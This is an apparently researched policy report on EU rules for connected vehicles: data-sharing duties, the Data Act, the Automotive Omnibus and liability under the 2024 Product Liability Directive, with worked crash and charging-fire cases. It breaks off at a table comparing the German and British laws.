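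Eleven EU countries now allow the system, but they have just over 15 per cent of the EU's population, according to Loupia (2026), in *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande*. EU-wide authorisation needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the population. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together have about 58 per cent, and the eleven have too few people to include any of them. These four could block authorisation on their own by withholding their support, but three of them could not, because a blocking minority must include at least four countries.

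The eleven countries may not all vote in favour either. Finland's transport agency said that its recognition did not commit the country to supporting the system in the EU vote, which could take place in December. If the EU refuses, the provisional approvals will end after a transition period, and the countries that recognised them will have to stop registering new cars with the system.

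## From 2022: duties to share traffic, charging and vehicle data

A navigation app can route drivers around a closed bridge only if its provider knows about the closure. The road authority has this information, but a provider that serves all of Europe cannot contact thousands of authorities every day. EU law therefore requires road authorities to share data about roads and charge point operators to share data about chargers. Since September 2025, manufacturers have also had to share much of the data from their cars if the user asks.

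### Road data and the national access points

In February 2022 the Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2022/670 on real-time traffic information. It fully replaced an older regulation in January 2025. Anyone who holds certain road data, such as speed limits, closures or weight limits, must make them accessible through the national access point. The regulation covers all public roads in the EU, with deadlines running until the end of 2027.

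It also requires app providers to include, at no extra cost to the user, the traffic restrictions and circulation plans that authorities publish in this way, as the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (2026) explains. A village that bans through traffic and publishes the ban in digital form can therefore expect navigation apps to take it into account.

The 2022 regulation applies only to data that already exist. The 2023 revision of the ITS Directive goes further by listing crucial data types that member states must make available by fixed dates. A road's speed limit, for example, must eventually exist as data and not just on a sign. The first deadline, 31 December 2025, covered closures and roadworks on the most important European routes, and safety data on the whole trans-European network and other motorways.

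A national access point often works as a catalogue. It describes data and shows where to get them, while the data can stay with the road authority or company that holds them. The descriptions need a common format so that a company looking for bridge heights in 27 countries doesn't have to learn a different format for each one. Only a quarter of member states reported using the European format for traffic data, according to the European Commission's analysis of their 2025 reports.

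Every member state now has an access point, but some are very basic and the data behind them are uneven. Most countries have current information on road closures for the whole trans-European network, while a few have none. Data on traffic rules are less complete. The Netherlands reported complete data on its environmental zones and none on other kinds of restricted zone. Austria supplied the permanent limits for bridges and tunnels but not the temporary ones. This omission could mislead a lorry driver if a bridge that normally carries 40 tonnes has a limit of 20 during repairs.

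Similarly, most countries with secure truck parking areas publish their locations, but far fewer publish whether spaces are free. One country reported full coverage of public truck parks but only 20 per cent of private ones. Germany plans to collect live parking data for all its motorways and publish them through its access point, so that it can stop installing roadside boards that show free spaces.

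Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. Most member states have named an authority to check compliance with the traffic data rules, but most reported no active checks. No country reported active checks for truck parking. The European Commission concluded that further enforcement may be necessary. It also pointed out that rail and air timetables usually exist in digital form already, so there is little technical reason for them to be missing from an access point.

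The availability figures are also harder to trust because governments supplied them, and most had not checked whether data holders in their country were complying. A figure of 100 per cent may mean that a dataset exists for every road, even if some of the data is wrong or out of date. An EU-funded project in 20 member states, which runs until 2028, is meant to help by letting app providers report errors to the authorities.

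### Free safety warnings

An older regulation, from 2013, covers warnings that drivers should receive free of charge where possible. It lists eight hazards:

- a temporarily slippery road
- animals, people, obstacles or debris on the road
- an unprotected accident site
- short-term roadworks
- reduced visibility
- a wrong-way driver
- an unmanaged blockage
- exceptional weather

Such warning services now cover 83 per cent of the trans-European road network, according to the European Commission. Seventeen member states reported coverage above 90 per cent and three reported less than 30 per cent. The Commission's report says six countries declared no service, but the staff analysis published with it says seven, which brings the total to the EU's 27 member states. Slovakia has data on slippery roads only from November to March, although a summer storm or spilled oil can also make roads slippery.

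Speed matters as much as coverage. Slovenia reported that between 2018 and 2025 it cut the time to detect an incident from six minutes to three, and the time to then inform users from three minutes to one. On a motorway with 25 cars a minute in one direction, this would reduce the number of cars reaching the hazard before users were warned from about 225 to about 100.

Cars can detect many hazards sooner than roadside equipment, and in more places. Germany reported that fixed sensors collect information on 51 per cent of its main network, while vehicle data cover 98 per cent. Several member states, manufacturers and service providers exchange such data through a partnership called Data for Road Safety.

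Outside such partnerships, little safety data from private companies can be found through the access points. One likely reason is that the 2013 regulation predates the large-scale use of vehicle data and is unclear about who has which duties. A carmaker whose servers detect ice on a bend might count as a service provider that must share the warning, or it might argue that it only collects technical data from its own products.

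The Commission is revising the regulation to clarify these roles. In April 2026, it expected to adopt the new version between July and September that year. Parliament and the Council can then take up to four months to object, so a text adopted at the end of September might not take effect until late January 2027.

### Charging data

The Alternative Fuels Infrastructure Regulation has required operators of public chargers to publish data for free since April 2025. The data include details that rarely change, such as location, opening hours, connector type and maximum power, and live data on whether the charger works, whether it is in use, and the price for a driver without a contract. Each operator must provide an interface through which other companies' software can fetch the data, and register that interface with the national access point.

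A driver may pay a different price from the published one. The commuter in the earlier example uses a mobility service provider, which sets its own price and may add a roaming fee. The regulation requires the provider to show that price before the session starts, but not to publish it through the access point. A comparison website that relied only on the access points could therefore rank chargers wrongly for many drivers who do not pay by bank card.

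It is much less clear how complete the data are for charging than for roads. The Commission's 2026 analysis of the national reports does not measure charging data, because it covers duties under the ITS Directive. The other results give some reason for caution, since permanent information was generally easier to obtain than the live information that a driver with a nearly empty battery needs. Gaps and errors also compound. If 90 per cent of chargers report their status and 90 per cent of those reports are right, a driver has correct information on only 81 per cent of chargers.

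The regulation also requires the Commission to open a common European access point by 31 December 2026, which would offer charging data from all the national access points. App providers would no longer need to connect to each country separately, but any data that operators had not published would still be missing.

### The common European mobility data space

In November 2023 the Commission set out a broader plan for combining transport data, called the common European mobility data space. The data would remain with their holders rather than move into one large database. The data space is meant to provide common technical and legal arrangements, so that a city, a bus company and a carmaker could find one another's data and agree on terms without negotiating everything from scratch.

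So far the data space consists mainly of preparation and pilots. The EU-funded project deployEMDS has been testing data sharing in nine cities and regions, including Barcelona, Milan and Stockholm. The organisations behind the national access points are working on common standards also meant to serve the data space. In their 2025 reports, member states still described connecting their C-ITS data to it as future work. The data space does not oblige anyone to share data, so a carmaker can keep its data to itself unless another law requires sharing.

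### What the Data Act requires of carmakers

That other law is often the Data Act, a 2023 EU regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products in general, from cars and wallboxes to washing machines. Its main idea is that the user of a product should have access to the data it generates, which was previously usually available only to the manufacturer.

For a car it works roughly as follows:

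1. The user asks the data holder, usually the manufacturer, for the car's data. The user may be the owner or someone with a contractual right to use the car, such as a leasing customer.
2. The data holder must supply the data free of charge, in the same quality as it has itself and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time.
3. The user can also have the data sent to a third party, such as a repairer or an insurer.
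4. The data holder may charge the third party reasonable compensation on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Large companies may have to pay a margin on top of the costs, but small and medium-sized ones pay only the costs of supplying the data.

The third party may use the data only for the purposes agreed with the user, and may not use them to develop a competing car. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data from the car. Personal data remain subject to the GDPR, so a leasing customer cannot simply obtain the routes of everyone who has driven the car.

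A manufacturer can withhold data on two main grounds. To protect trade secrets, it can require confidentiality measures and, in exceptional cases, refuse access if disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. The parties can also restrict access that would undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people's health, safety or security. A manufacturer that refuses on either ground has to notify the national authority, which should discourage routine refusals.

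The act covers only "readily available" data, which may be its most important limit. If a car's design keeps a measurement inside the component that produced it, the manufacturer does not have to extract it. The manufacturer decides what the car stores and transmits, so it has a good deal of influence over its own duties. Since 12 September 2026, newly marketed products have had to give users direct access to data where relevant and technically feasible, but a manufacturer can argue that only access through its back end is feasible.

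The act also distinguishes between kinds of data, which are hard to tell apart in a car. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) is meant to help, and *Navigating the Data Act*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, summarises the guidance's main categories. Raw data, such as wheel speed or brake pressure, come straight from a sensor. Pre-processed data have had some processing to make them more usable. Manufacturers must share both. According to Mondaq's *The EU Data Act has taken effect*, they do not have to share inferred or derived data that amount to entirely new information, such as predictions.

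### One wheel-slip reading and three uses

Suppose the commuter's car brakes before a bend on a cold morning. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), but the surface of one tyre is turning at only 18. The wheel slip is the difference as a share of the car's speed:

(20 − 18) / 20 = 10 per cent

Wheel speed is raw data under the Commission's guidance. The *Data Act interpretation guide* (January 2025) from PFA, a French industry body, had classified wheel rotation as pre-processed, but this difference has little effect because manufacturers must share both raw and pre-processed data. The guide also counted simple arithmetic on raw data as pre-processing, so the slip figure probably falls within the act too, provided it leaves the brake control unit.

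A warning such as "ice on the bend" is different. A wheel can also slip because of a worn tyre or gravel, so the manufacturer's servers have to compare several cars. Suppose the bend is icy on one morning in a thousand, three cars in ten slip when there is ice, and one in a hundred slips when there is none. After one car slips, the probability of ice is about 3 per cent. If the next car also slips, it rises to 47 per cent, and after a third, to 96 per cent. The warning is therefore inferred from several sources, and probably counts as derived data that the Data Act does not cover.

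This example also shows why manufacturers should pool such readings. If a company made one in five of the cars on that road, an average of 15 cars would pass before it had readings from three of its own.

The rules for the same reading depend on what someone wants to do with it:

| Use | Who must share | Who may share | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard warning | Road operators and service providers that collect safety data; unclear for carmakers | Carmakers, through voluntary partnerships | The 2013 regulation does not define the roles clearly |
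| Repair | The manufacturer: diagnostic data to independent repairers, other data at the user's request | The user | The reading may never leave the car |
| Insurance | The manufacturer, but only at the user's request | The user | The insurer has no right of its own; GDPR |

Vehicle type-approval law also requires manufacturers to give independent workshops the diagnostic and repair information they need, for which manufacturers may charge a reasonable fee. If a manufacturer keeps a car's repair history in a central database, independent workshops can read it and record their own work in it free of charge. A faulty wheel-speed sensor would normally leave a fault code that a workshop can read through the diagnostic connector, but an ordinary slip on ice would not, because nothing is broken.

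An insurer might want to know how often the driver brakes hard enough to make the wheels slip. The user can ask the manufacturer to send the insurer the readings, but the data protection authorities advise that insurers should receive only a score. A driving score is probably derived data, so the manufacturer could refuse to share it but would have to share the more intrusive raw data. A sensible solution would be for the user to have the raw data sent to an independent company, which would calculate the score and pass only that to the insurer.

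Trade secrets should rarely prevent this data sharing. A single wheel-speed reading reveals almost nothing about a car's design, though detailed recordings of thousands of emergency stops might help a competitor work out how the manufacturer tunes its anti-lock brakes. The safety limit is also a poor reason to withhold a reading that has already reached the back end, since sending a copy to a workshop does not affect the car.

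### The dispute over direct access

Repairers, parts suppliers, insurers and leasing companies want more than the Data Act gives them. A workshop that services twelve makes of car may have to deal with a different interface, contract and price for each. The act requires a commonly used, machine-readable format, but not that all manufacturers use the same one. A leasing company with cars from many manufacturers has a similar problem when it compares mileage and battery condition.

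They also want access to the car's functions. A car-sharing company may need to unlock the doors remotely, and an independent workshop would like to show a service reminder on the dashboard, as the manufacturer can. MLex's *Carmakers receive guidance on how EU’s Data Act relates to vehicle data* (2025) pointed out that the Commission's guidance leaves out access to vehicle functions. In CLEPA's *Joint call for regulatory action on access to in-vehicle data*, parts suppliers and other businesses asked for a separate law on data, functions and resources in the car. Tyre makers welcomed the guidance but repeated the request, according to the European Rubber Journal's *ETRMA welcomes EU guidance on vehicle data act* (2025).

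Manufacturers generally prefer to provide data through their back-end servers rather than give others direct access to the car. They argue that every additional connection gives attackers another way in, and that UN Regulation 155 makes the manufacturer responsible for the car's cybersecurity, whoever uses the connection. They also have to pay for the servers, the mobile data and the staff who run the interfaces.

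After researchers hacked a Jeep, Fiat Chrysler put a secure gateway in front of its cars' diagnostic connectors. Independent workshops could still read some data, but for much of their work they had to register, pay for a subscription and connect to the company's server. The repair chains ATU and Carglass challenged this in a German court. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer may not impose conditions on diagnostic access beyond those in type-approval law, even for cybersecurity.

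The ruling helped repairers but exposed a gap in the law, because someone who can write to a car's control units through the connector can do serious damage. The solution is to put the necessary security checks into the legislation, so that they apply equally to the manufacturer's dealers and their competitors. The Commission has been preparing new rules on diagnostic information. According to IGARR (2025), an institute that follows vehicle regulation, these would include equal access by means other than the standard connector, and better information for repairing batteries and driver assistance systems.

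Security is a strong argument against letting many companies send commands to a car, but a much weaker one against letting them read data from a server, because a workshop that receives a copy of the wheel speeds cannot use it to apply the brakes. Copies do create a privacy risk, since each recipient could suffer a leak like Cariad's, but keeping all the data with the manufacturer did not prevent that leak.

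Routing data through its back end also gives the manufacturer a commercial advantage. It can see which customers send their data to which competitors, and might offer those customers a discount on their next service. The Data Act prohibits manufacturers from using the data to gain insights into a third party's business, but a competitor would struggle to prove a breach.

Price could matter as much as access. If a manufacturer charged €3 per car per month, a workshop with 400 regular customers would pay €14,400 a year, probably more than it could earn from the data. The act limits what small workshops pay to the manufacturer's costs, which should protect them from such prices, but the limit still depends on how the manufacturer calculates those costs. As of September 2025, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on reasonable compensation, according to Autopromotec, an Italian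 trade fair for the repair industry.

The Digital Omnibus would amend the Data Act, including its rules on trade secrets. In CLEPA's *Automotive suppliers warn against weakening the EU Data Act* (2025), the suppliers' association feared that the package would weaken the act only weeks after it began to apply. Public transport companies have similar worries because they depend on manufacturers for data about their vehicles. UITP's *Vehicle Operational Data Access in Public Transport* (2026) lists battery condition, energy use, braking behaviour and fault codes among the data that operators need to repair buses before they break down. In UTPF's *Preserving Europe’s leadership on fair and effective access to connected vehicle data* (2026), national transport associations asked Parliament and the Council to preserve existing access to vehicle data.

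### The Automotive Omnibus

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package for the car industry, the Automotive Omnibus. It is mainly meant to cut costs, by an expected €706 million a year. It does not settle the dispute over vehicle data. The Commission limited the package to vehicle-specific laws, which excluded the Data Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

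The European Commission's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles* (2025) would give the Commission power only over data from the devices that monitor a car's emissions, fuel use and electricity consumption on the road. The Commission could specify how cars transmit these readings and how authorities use them to check whether a model complies with the rules. Manufacturers could then send the data once, in one format, instead of connecting to a different system in each country. The proposal gives repairers and insurers no right to this data.

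Under the second power, the Commission could adopt delegated acts on the hardware and communication that electric cars need for smart and bi-directional charging. Without common rules, a car might be able to feed electricity back to the grid in one country but not in the next. This is especially a problem with alternating-current charging, because the car itself then contains the equipment that converts the battery's power for the grid. The commuter's car would therefore have to meet the German grid rules at home and the Dutch ones at work.

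On 4 November 2026, Parliament's environment, internal market and transport committees backed an amended text by 105 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026). The committees want to require the Commission to adopt the charging rules by 31 December 2027, whereas the Commission's proposal would only allow it to do so. They also want member states to recognise one another's authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles, which the signatories of the June testbed declaration only promised to strive for.

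The most disputed addition concerns bi-directional charging. The committees' text would require every new electric car to be able to feed electricity back to the grid from 2030, according to the FPÖ (2026), an Austrian right-wing party whose MEP Elisabeth Dieringer voted against it. She objected that the text included no off switch and that people who plug in overnight should expect the grid to wear out their batteries.

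The second objection goes too far. A car that can supply the grid does so only when connected to a suitable charger that signals it to. But the request for an off switch is reasonable, since the battery belongs to the owner and extra charging cycles cause some wear. Requiring all new cars to have this ability would also increase the security risk, because the simulated attack in which thousands of cars feed power into the grid at once would be more realistic if most cars and chargers worked in both directions. That is a good reason for the new interface rules to include encryption and limits on sudden changes.

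The carmakers' association ACEA has asked for an amendment to clarify what manufacturers would have to do about such charging. The full Parliament was due to vote on the committees' text at its December 2026 session. If Parliament approves it, negotiations with the Council can begin, and these may still change the details considerably.

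## From 2024: who pays when a connected system causes harm

After a road crash in the EU, the victim normally claims first from a motor insurer. EU laws dating back to 1972 require vehicle owners to insure against harm to other people. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021) sets minimum cover of €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person for injuries, and €1.3 million per accident for property damage. If the car has no insurance or nobody can identify it, a national body pays.

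Member states decide when the owner or driver is liable, according to an official EU summary. In Germany the holder, the person who keeps and runs the vehicle, is liable for injuries from its operation even when not at fault. In the Netherlands an adult cyclist hit by a car usually recovers at least half of the loss, even if the cyclist was mostly to blame. The compulsory insurance does not cover the driver's own injuries or damage to the driver's car.

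The manufacturer usually faces a claim later, after an insurer has paid the victim. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over this claim against the manufacturer, which lawyers call recourse.

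The ITS Directive has no liability system of its own and refers to existing EU and national law. The European Commission reported in April 2026 that it had included liability provisions in the delegated regulations under the directive, but there is still no delegated regulation for C-ITS.

### Why connected systems strain the 1985 rules

The 1985 rules work well for a car with a cracked brake disc, but less well for the car in the earlier example, which braked without cause the morning after an update. The rules exempt manufacturers from liability for defects that probably arose after the car left the factory, so the manufacturer could argue that the car was sound at that point. It could also dispute whether software is a product.

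The other driver would then have to show whether the fault lay in the update, the supplier's camera software or a message from outside. Most of the data that could show this are on the manufacturer's servers.

A single bad update can also injure many people. The old directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for one defect, and Germany set its cap for injuries at €85 million. If an update injured 5,000 people and each lost €50,000, the damage would total €250 million, and under the German cap each person would recover only about a third of their loss.

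### What the new directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes most of these obstacles, including the cap. It applies to products first sold from 9 December 2026. The start date was originally a day later, but the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Roughly 10 million new cars are sold in the EU each year, so after a year the new directive will cover only about 4 per cent of the cars on EU roads.

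Software now counts as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so a wrong fact in an e-book creates no product liability. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a business, but a carmaker that builds it into a car is liable for defects in the software.

The directive also covers related services, which are digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Such a service counts as a component of the car if the carmaker supplies it or consents to its connection. Merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. The directive excludes internet access, but a car that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can itself be defective.

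The manufacturer's control now continues after the sale for as long as it can send updates. During that time, it is liable for defects that its software or related services introduce, and for failing to supply a security update that the product needs to stay safe. An owner who negligently fails to install an available update may lose some or all of the compensation.

The victim still has to prove the case, but with more help:

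1. The victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.
2. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
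3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the victim would have to explain how an AI system works, it is enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

If a car lacks a legally required data recorder, the second step applies, because leaving out the recorder breaks a safety rule. This prevents manufacturers from gaining an advantage by recording nothing.

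Manufacturers still have several defences. They are not liable for a defect caused by complying with the law, or for one that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of private data. They cannot claim for property used only for work, the defective product itself, privacy breaches or purely financial losses, such as the cost of a flight missed because of a faulty traffic light.

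The time limit fits connected cars badly. Claims expire ten years after the product was first sold, and an ordinary update does not restart the period. If a car sold in January 2027 receives a faulty brake update in February 2037, the claim against its maker may have expired before the accident. The victim could argue that the update was a substantial modification, which starts a new period, or that it was a separate product. Since many cars stay on the road longer than ten years, courts will probably have to decide this.

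### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

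Germany's parliament eventually passed the new law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the rules apply from 9 December. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill in parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

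A directive does not by itself create duties between a cyclist and a car company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts have to use the old national law and interpret it in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft does not let manufacturers escape liability by showing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany, the Netherlands and at least seven other countries keep that defence. This could matter for driving systems based on machine learning, whose makers may argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also use milder wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties".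 Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly allow this change, so the courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for claims against people or organisations at fault. It would have allowed courts to order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a defendant had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

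Technology companies and some governments had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and that a third law would overlap with them. Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the proposal, objected that its withdrawal would leave victims with 27 sets of national rules and mainly benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups pointed out that product liability does not apply to someone who uses a sound AI system carelessly.

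In road traffic, this gap mainly affects people harmed by organisations that use AI without making it, such as a city that buys software to control its traffic lights. Someone injured because the city set up the software wrongly must prove fault under national law, without the help with evidence that the proposed directive would have provided. The directive would have closed only part of the gap, because the victim would still have had to show that the city had breached a duty.

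### What driving data recorders store

Three kinds of record may help to reconstruct a crash:

| Record | What it stores | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder, in all new EU cars since July 2024 | Speed, braking and the state of safety systems, from about five seconds before a crash until just after it | Date, place, the car's identity, camera images, messages from outside |
| Automated driving log, required for automated lane keeping | When the system was on, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | What the sensors detected and why the system acted |
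| German Level 4 record | Position, speed, software version, quality of the connection, commands and information received from outside | Camera images |

The event data recorder keeps the five seconds before a crash. A car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, so the recording includes most of the approach to a junction. It can show that the car did not brake, but not that a message had indicated a green light. The recorder also saves data only after an impact or a similar trigger, so it records nothing when a parked car catches fire.

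The automated driving log shows whether the person or the system was driving. But its timestamps only need to be accurate to the second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. The log may therefore be too imprecise to establish whether the car crossed the stop line before or after a signal changed.

Germany's list is the most useful for connected cars because it includes information the car receives from outside. German law requires the vehicle's holder to store these data after events such as accidents, near misses and interventions by the remote supervisor. But the car's record shows only what the car received. To find out whether the message was wrong, an investigator also needs the junction's log, with timestamps that match the car's clock. The EU still has no C-ITS specifications that would require a roadside unit to keep the messages it has sent.

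### First case: a wrong signal and an injured cyclist

In spring 2027 a new Level 4 taxi approaches a junction in the German border town. A lorry blocks its cameras' view of the lights. Because of a software error, the junction's controller reports the left-turn lane's green phase as the green phase for the lane going straight on. A service provider passes this signal timing message to the taxi, which enters the junction on red and hits a cyclist. The cyclist loses €30,000 in earnings and a €3,000 bicycle, needs treatment costing €90,000 and is entitled to €40,000 for pain and suffering. The total is €163,000.

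The taxi's motor insurer pays. The claim is based on the holder's liability, so it requires proof only that the taxi's operation caused the injury, and nobody has to explain the message. The cyclist's health insurer may pay for the treatment first and then reclaim the €90,000 from the motor insurer.

The motor insurer can then try to recover its money:

| Possible payer | Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Where it may fail |
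|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Product liability | The taxi was less safe than the public may expect, and this caused the crash | The message or sensor data no longer exist |
| Service provider | Product liability for a component, or its contract with the carmaker | The data feed was defective and the carmaker had consented to it | The feed may count as mere information; the contract may limit recourse |
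| Maker of the controller | Product liability | Its software produced the wrong message | The city may have entered wrong data |
| City | Public liability under national law | Usually fault | The city followed normal practice |
| Remote supervisor or taxi company | Negligence | A careless decision, or too few staff | The taxi never asked for help |

The carmaker is the best party to sue. EU approval rules require manufacturers to analyse what happens when outside equipment fails, and researchers have published work on false traffic messages for years, so the carmaker could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the danger. A taxi that crosses a junction relying on a message its cameras cannot confirm is probably defective, whoever caused the error. A defect is even more likely if the message contained only a prediction, since adaptive lights often change their timing.

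A carmaker that pays can seek contributions from other companies liable for the same damage. A message feed that the carmaker has bought from a service provider is probably a component of the taxi, but an open broadcast from a roadside unit probably isn't, because the carmaker has only made it possible for the taxi to receive it. The controller's maker can still be liable for its own product in that case.

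Liability also depends on the type of error. If the controller's software assigned the green phase to the wrong lane, the software was defective. If a city engineer typed a wrong lane number into the junction map, the mistake may count as information, which the directive does not cover. The injured cyclist would then have a claim only against the city.

Claims against cities are harder because they depend on national public law. In Germany, the victim usually has to show that an official negligently breached a duty. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia also compensates people for unlawful official measures even if no official was at fault. In 1986, Germany's highest civil court applied this rule to a traffic light that showed green in conflicting directions. It is unclear whether a court would treat a radio message the same way, since the message only describes the legal instruction given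 by the light.

A city that develops its own control software could also be liable as a manufacturer, because the directive includes those who make a product for their own use. It also mentions products made for publicly funded services. Cities with skilled software teams might therefore take on more liability than those that buy a finished system.

Recourse may also not be worth the cost. Suppose the insurer spends €60,000 on lawyers and technical experts for an even chance of recovering the €163,000. On average, it gains €81,500 − €60,000 = €21,500, before counting the risk of paying the other side's costs. It would lose money pursuing a €10,000 repair this way. Motor insurers will therefore probably not try to recover many small losses from bad software, and car owners will pay for them through their premiums.

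#### If an attacker sent the message

An attacker who falsified the message would be liable for the full damage, but may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay. The carmaker cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker if a security flaw made the taxi defective. This is one of the directive's most valuable rules for connected systems, because without it the victim might have a claim only against an attacker nobody can find.

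The position of motor insurance is less certain. In *Opinion of Advocate General Medina delivered on 16 July 2026*, Medina (2026) considered a Spanish case in which a driver had deliberately run someone over, and concluded that EU law does not oblige member states to have motor insurers or guarantee funds cover deliberate harm. Such opinions advise the EU's Court of Justice but do not bind it.

The case concerned a driver's intent. A hacked taxi has no driver who wants to hurt anyone, so the crash could still count as an accident. But an insurer could argue that the harm was deliberate because the attacker intended it. In the introductory recitals of the 2021 directive, the European Parliament and Council state that countries which exclude deliberate harm should offer victims compensation as close as possible to what motor insurance would pay. Medina considered the recitals not binding on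 their own. Lawmakers should make clear that motor insurance covers victims of a remote attack on a vehicle, whatever the attacker intended.

### Second case: a faulty charging command and a battery fire

A private electric car is charging at a public fast charger. After an update to the operator's back end, the charger delivers more current than the car requests. The car should disconnect its battery, as the car in the laboratory test probably did, but its protection fails too. The battery catches fire.

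| Damage | Amount | Covered by the new directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's burns | €25,000 | Yes |
| Driver's car | €35,000 | Yes, if the charger was defective; no, if only the car was |
| Neighbouring private car | €18,000 | Yes |
| Plumber's van, used only for work | €30,000 | No |
| Charging station, owned by a company | €60,000 | No |

Even if the charger was defective, the directive covers only €78,000 of the €168,000. It would cover the damage to the van if the plumber owned the van personally and also used it for family shopping.

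The owners of the neighbouring car and the van can first claim from the burning car's motor insurer. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice decided that motor insurance covered a fire in a car that had been parked in a private garage for more than a day. Medina describes parking as a natural and necessary step in using a vehicle for transport. Charging probably counts as use too, but the claim also requires that national law make the car's holder liable. The insurer could object that the danger came from the charger, but the claim is stronger if the car's own protection failed.

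The driver cannot use that insurance for the burns or the car. A health insurer pays for the treatment, and comprehensive insurance, if the driver has it, pays for the car. Both can then pursue the companies responsible:

| Possible payer | Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the charger | Product liability | The charger was defective and caused the fire | The error came from the operator's software |
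| Carmaker | Product liability | The battery protection was defective | No compensation for the car itself |
| Maker of the back end | Product liability for software | The update produced the wrong command | It is insolvent, or no record of the command survives |
| Charge point operator | Negligence, or product liability if it counts as a manufacturer | Carelessness, or a defect | It used approved equipment properly |
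| Mobility service provider | Contract with the driver | It failed to provide safe charging | No contract with the neighbours |

The grid company is unlikely to pay because its signal can only lower the charger's power. The operator can count as a manufacturer if it develops its own back end or sells the charger under its own name. Many operators put their brand on chargers that another company built, which may expose them to unexpected claims.

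The driver could be worse off if the carmaker supplied the charger. The directive does not cover damage to a product caused by a defective component that the product's manufacturer connected to it or allowed others to connect. A court might treat a charger supplied as part of the car's charging system as such a component. The driver could then claim for the burns and the neighbour for the other car, but the driver could not claim under the directive for the €35,000 car.

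If the operator installed the charger in 2023 and the driver bought the car in 2027, the old rules apply to the charger and the new ones to the car. The charger's maker could argue that the defect came with a later update. The carmaker could not argue this about its own software, so the victims might do better to claim against the carmaker, even though the charger sent the wrong command.

Proof is the hardest part. The fire may have destroyed the car's own data, so the logs from the charger and the back end become crucial. A court can order a defendant to disclose these logs, but the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. A driver who sues only the charger's maker may therefore be unable to get the operator's log. Suing all the companies together solves this but increases the risk of high legal costs.

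After a fire during charging, the victim must establish whether the car or the charger malfunctioned, even if it seems obvious that one of them did. If an expert puts the probability at 70 per cent for the charger and 30 per cent for the car, the charger's maker will probably have to pay. If it is 50 per cent for each, a court that takes "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent could reject both claims, although at least one product must have been defective. The directive does not define "likely", so courts in different countries may decide such a case differently.

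The directive lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from a small software firm. The manufacturer then bears the cost of the firm's mistake, but the victim's rights stay the same. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, according to Freeman and colleagues, and the German government considered existing contract law sufficient.

If an attacker caused the overcharging, the victims would have to show that the charger's weak security was a defect. The maker would not be exempt on the ground that the law did not require encryption, because that defence applies only when the law causes the defect, and nothing prohibited encryption. For chargers sold from 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will make such claims easier, since a breach of its safety requirements can lead a court to presume a defect.

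### The German and British models

Germany and Britain have adapted their laws to driverless cars. Germany's 2021 law relies partly on a technical supervisor, who can switch off a Level 4 vehicle remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 instead makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. That company will often be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software.

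| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
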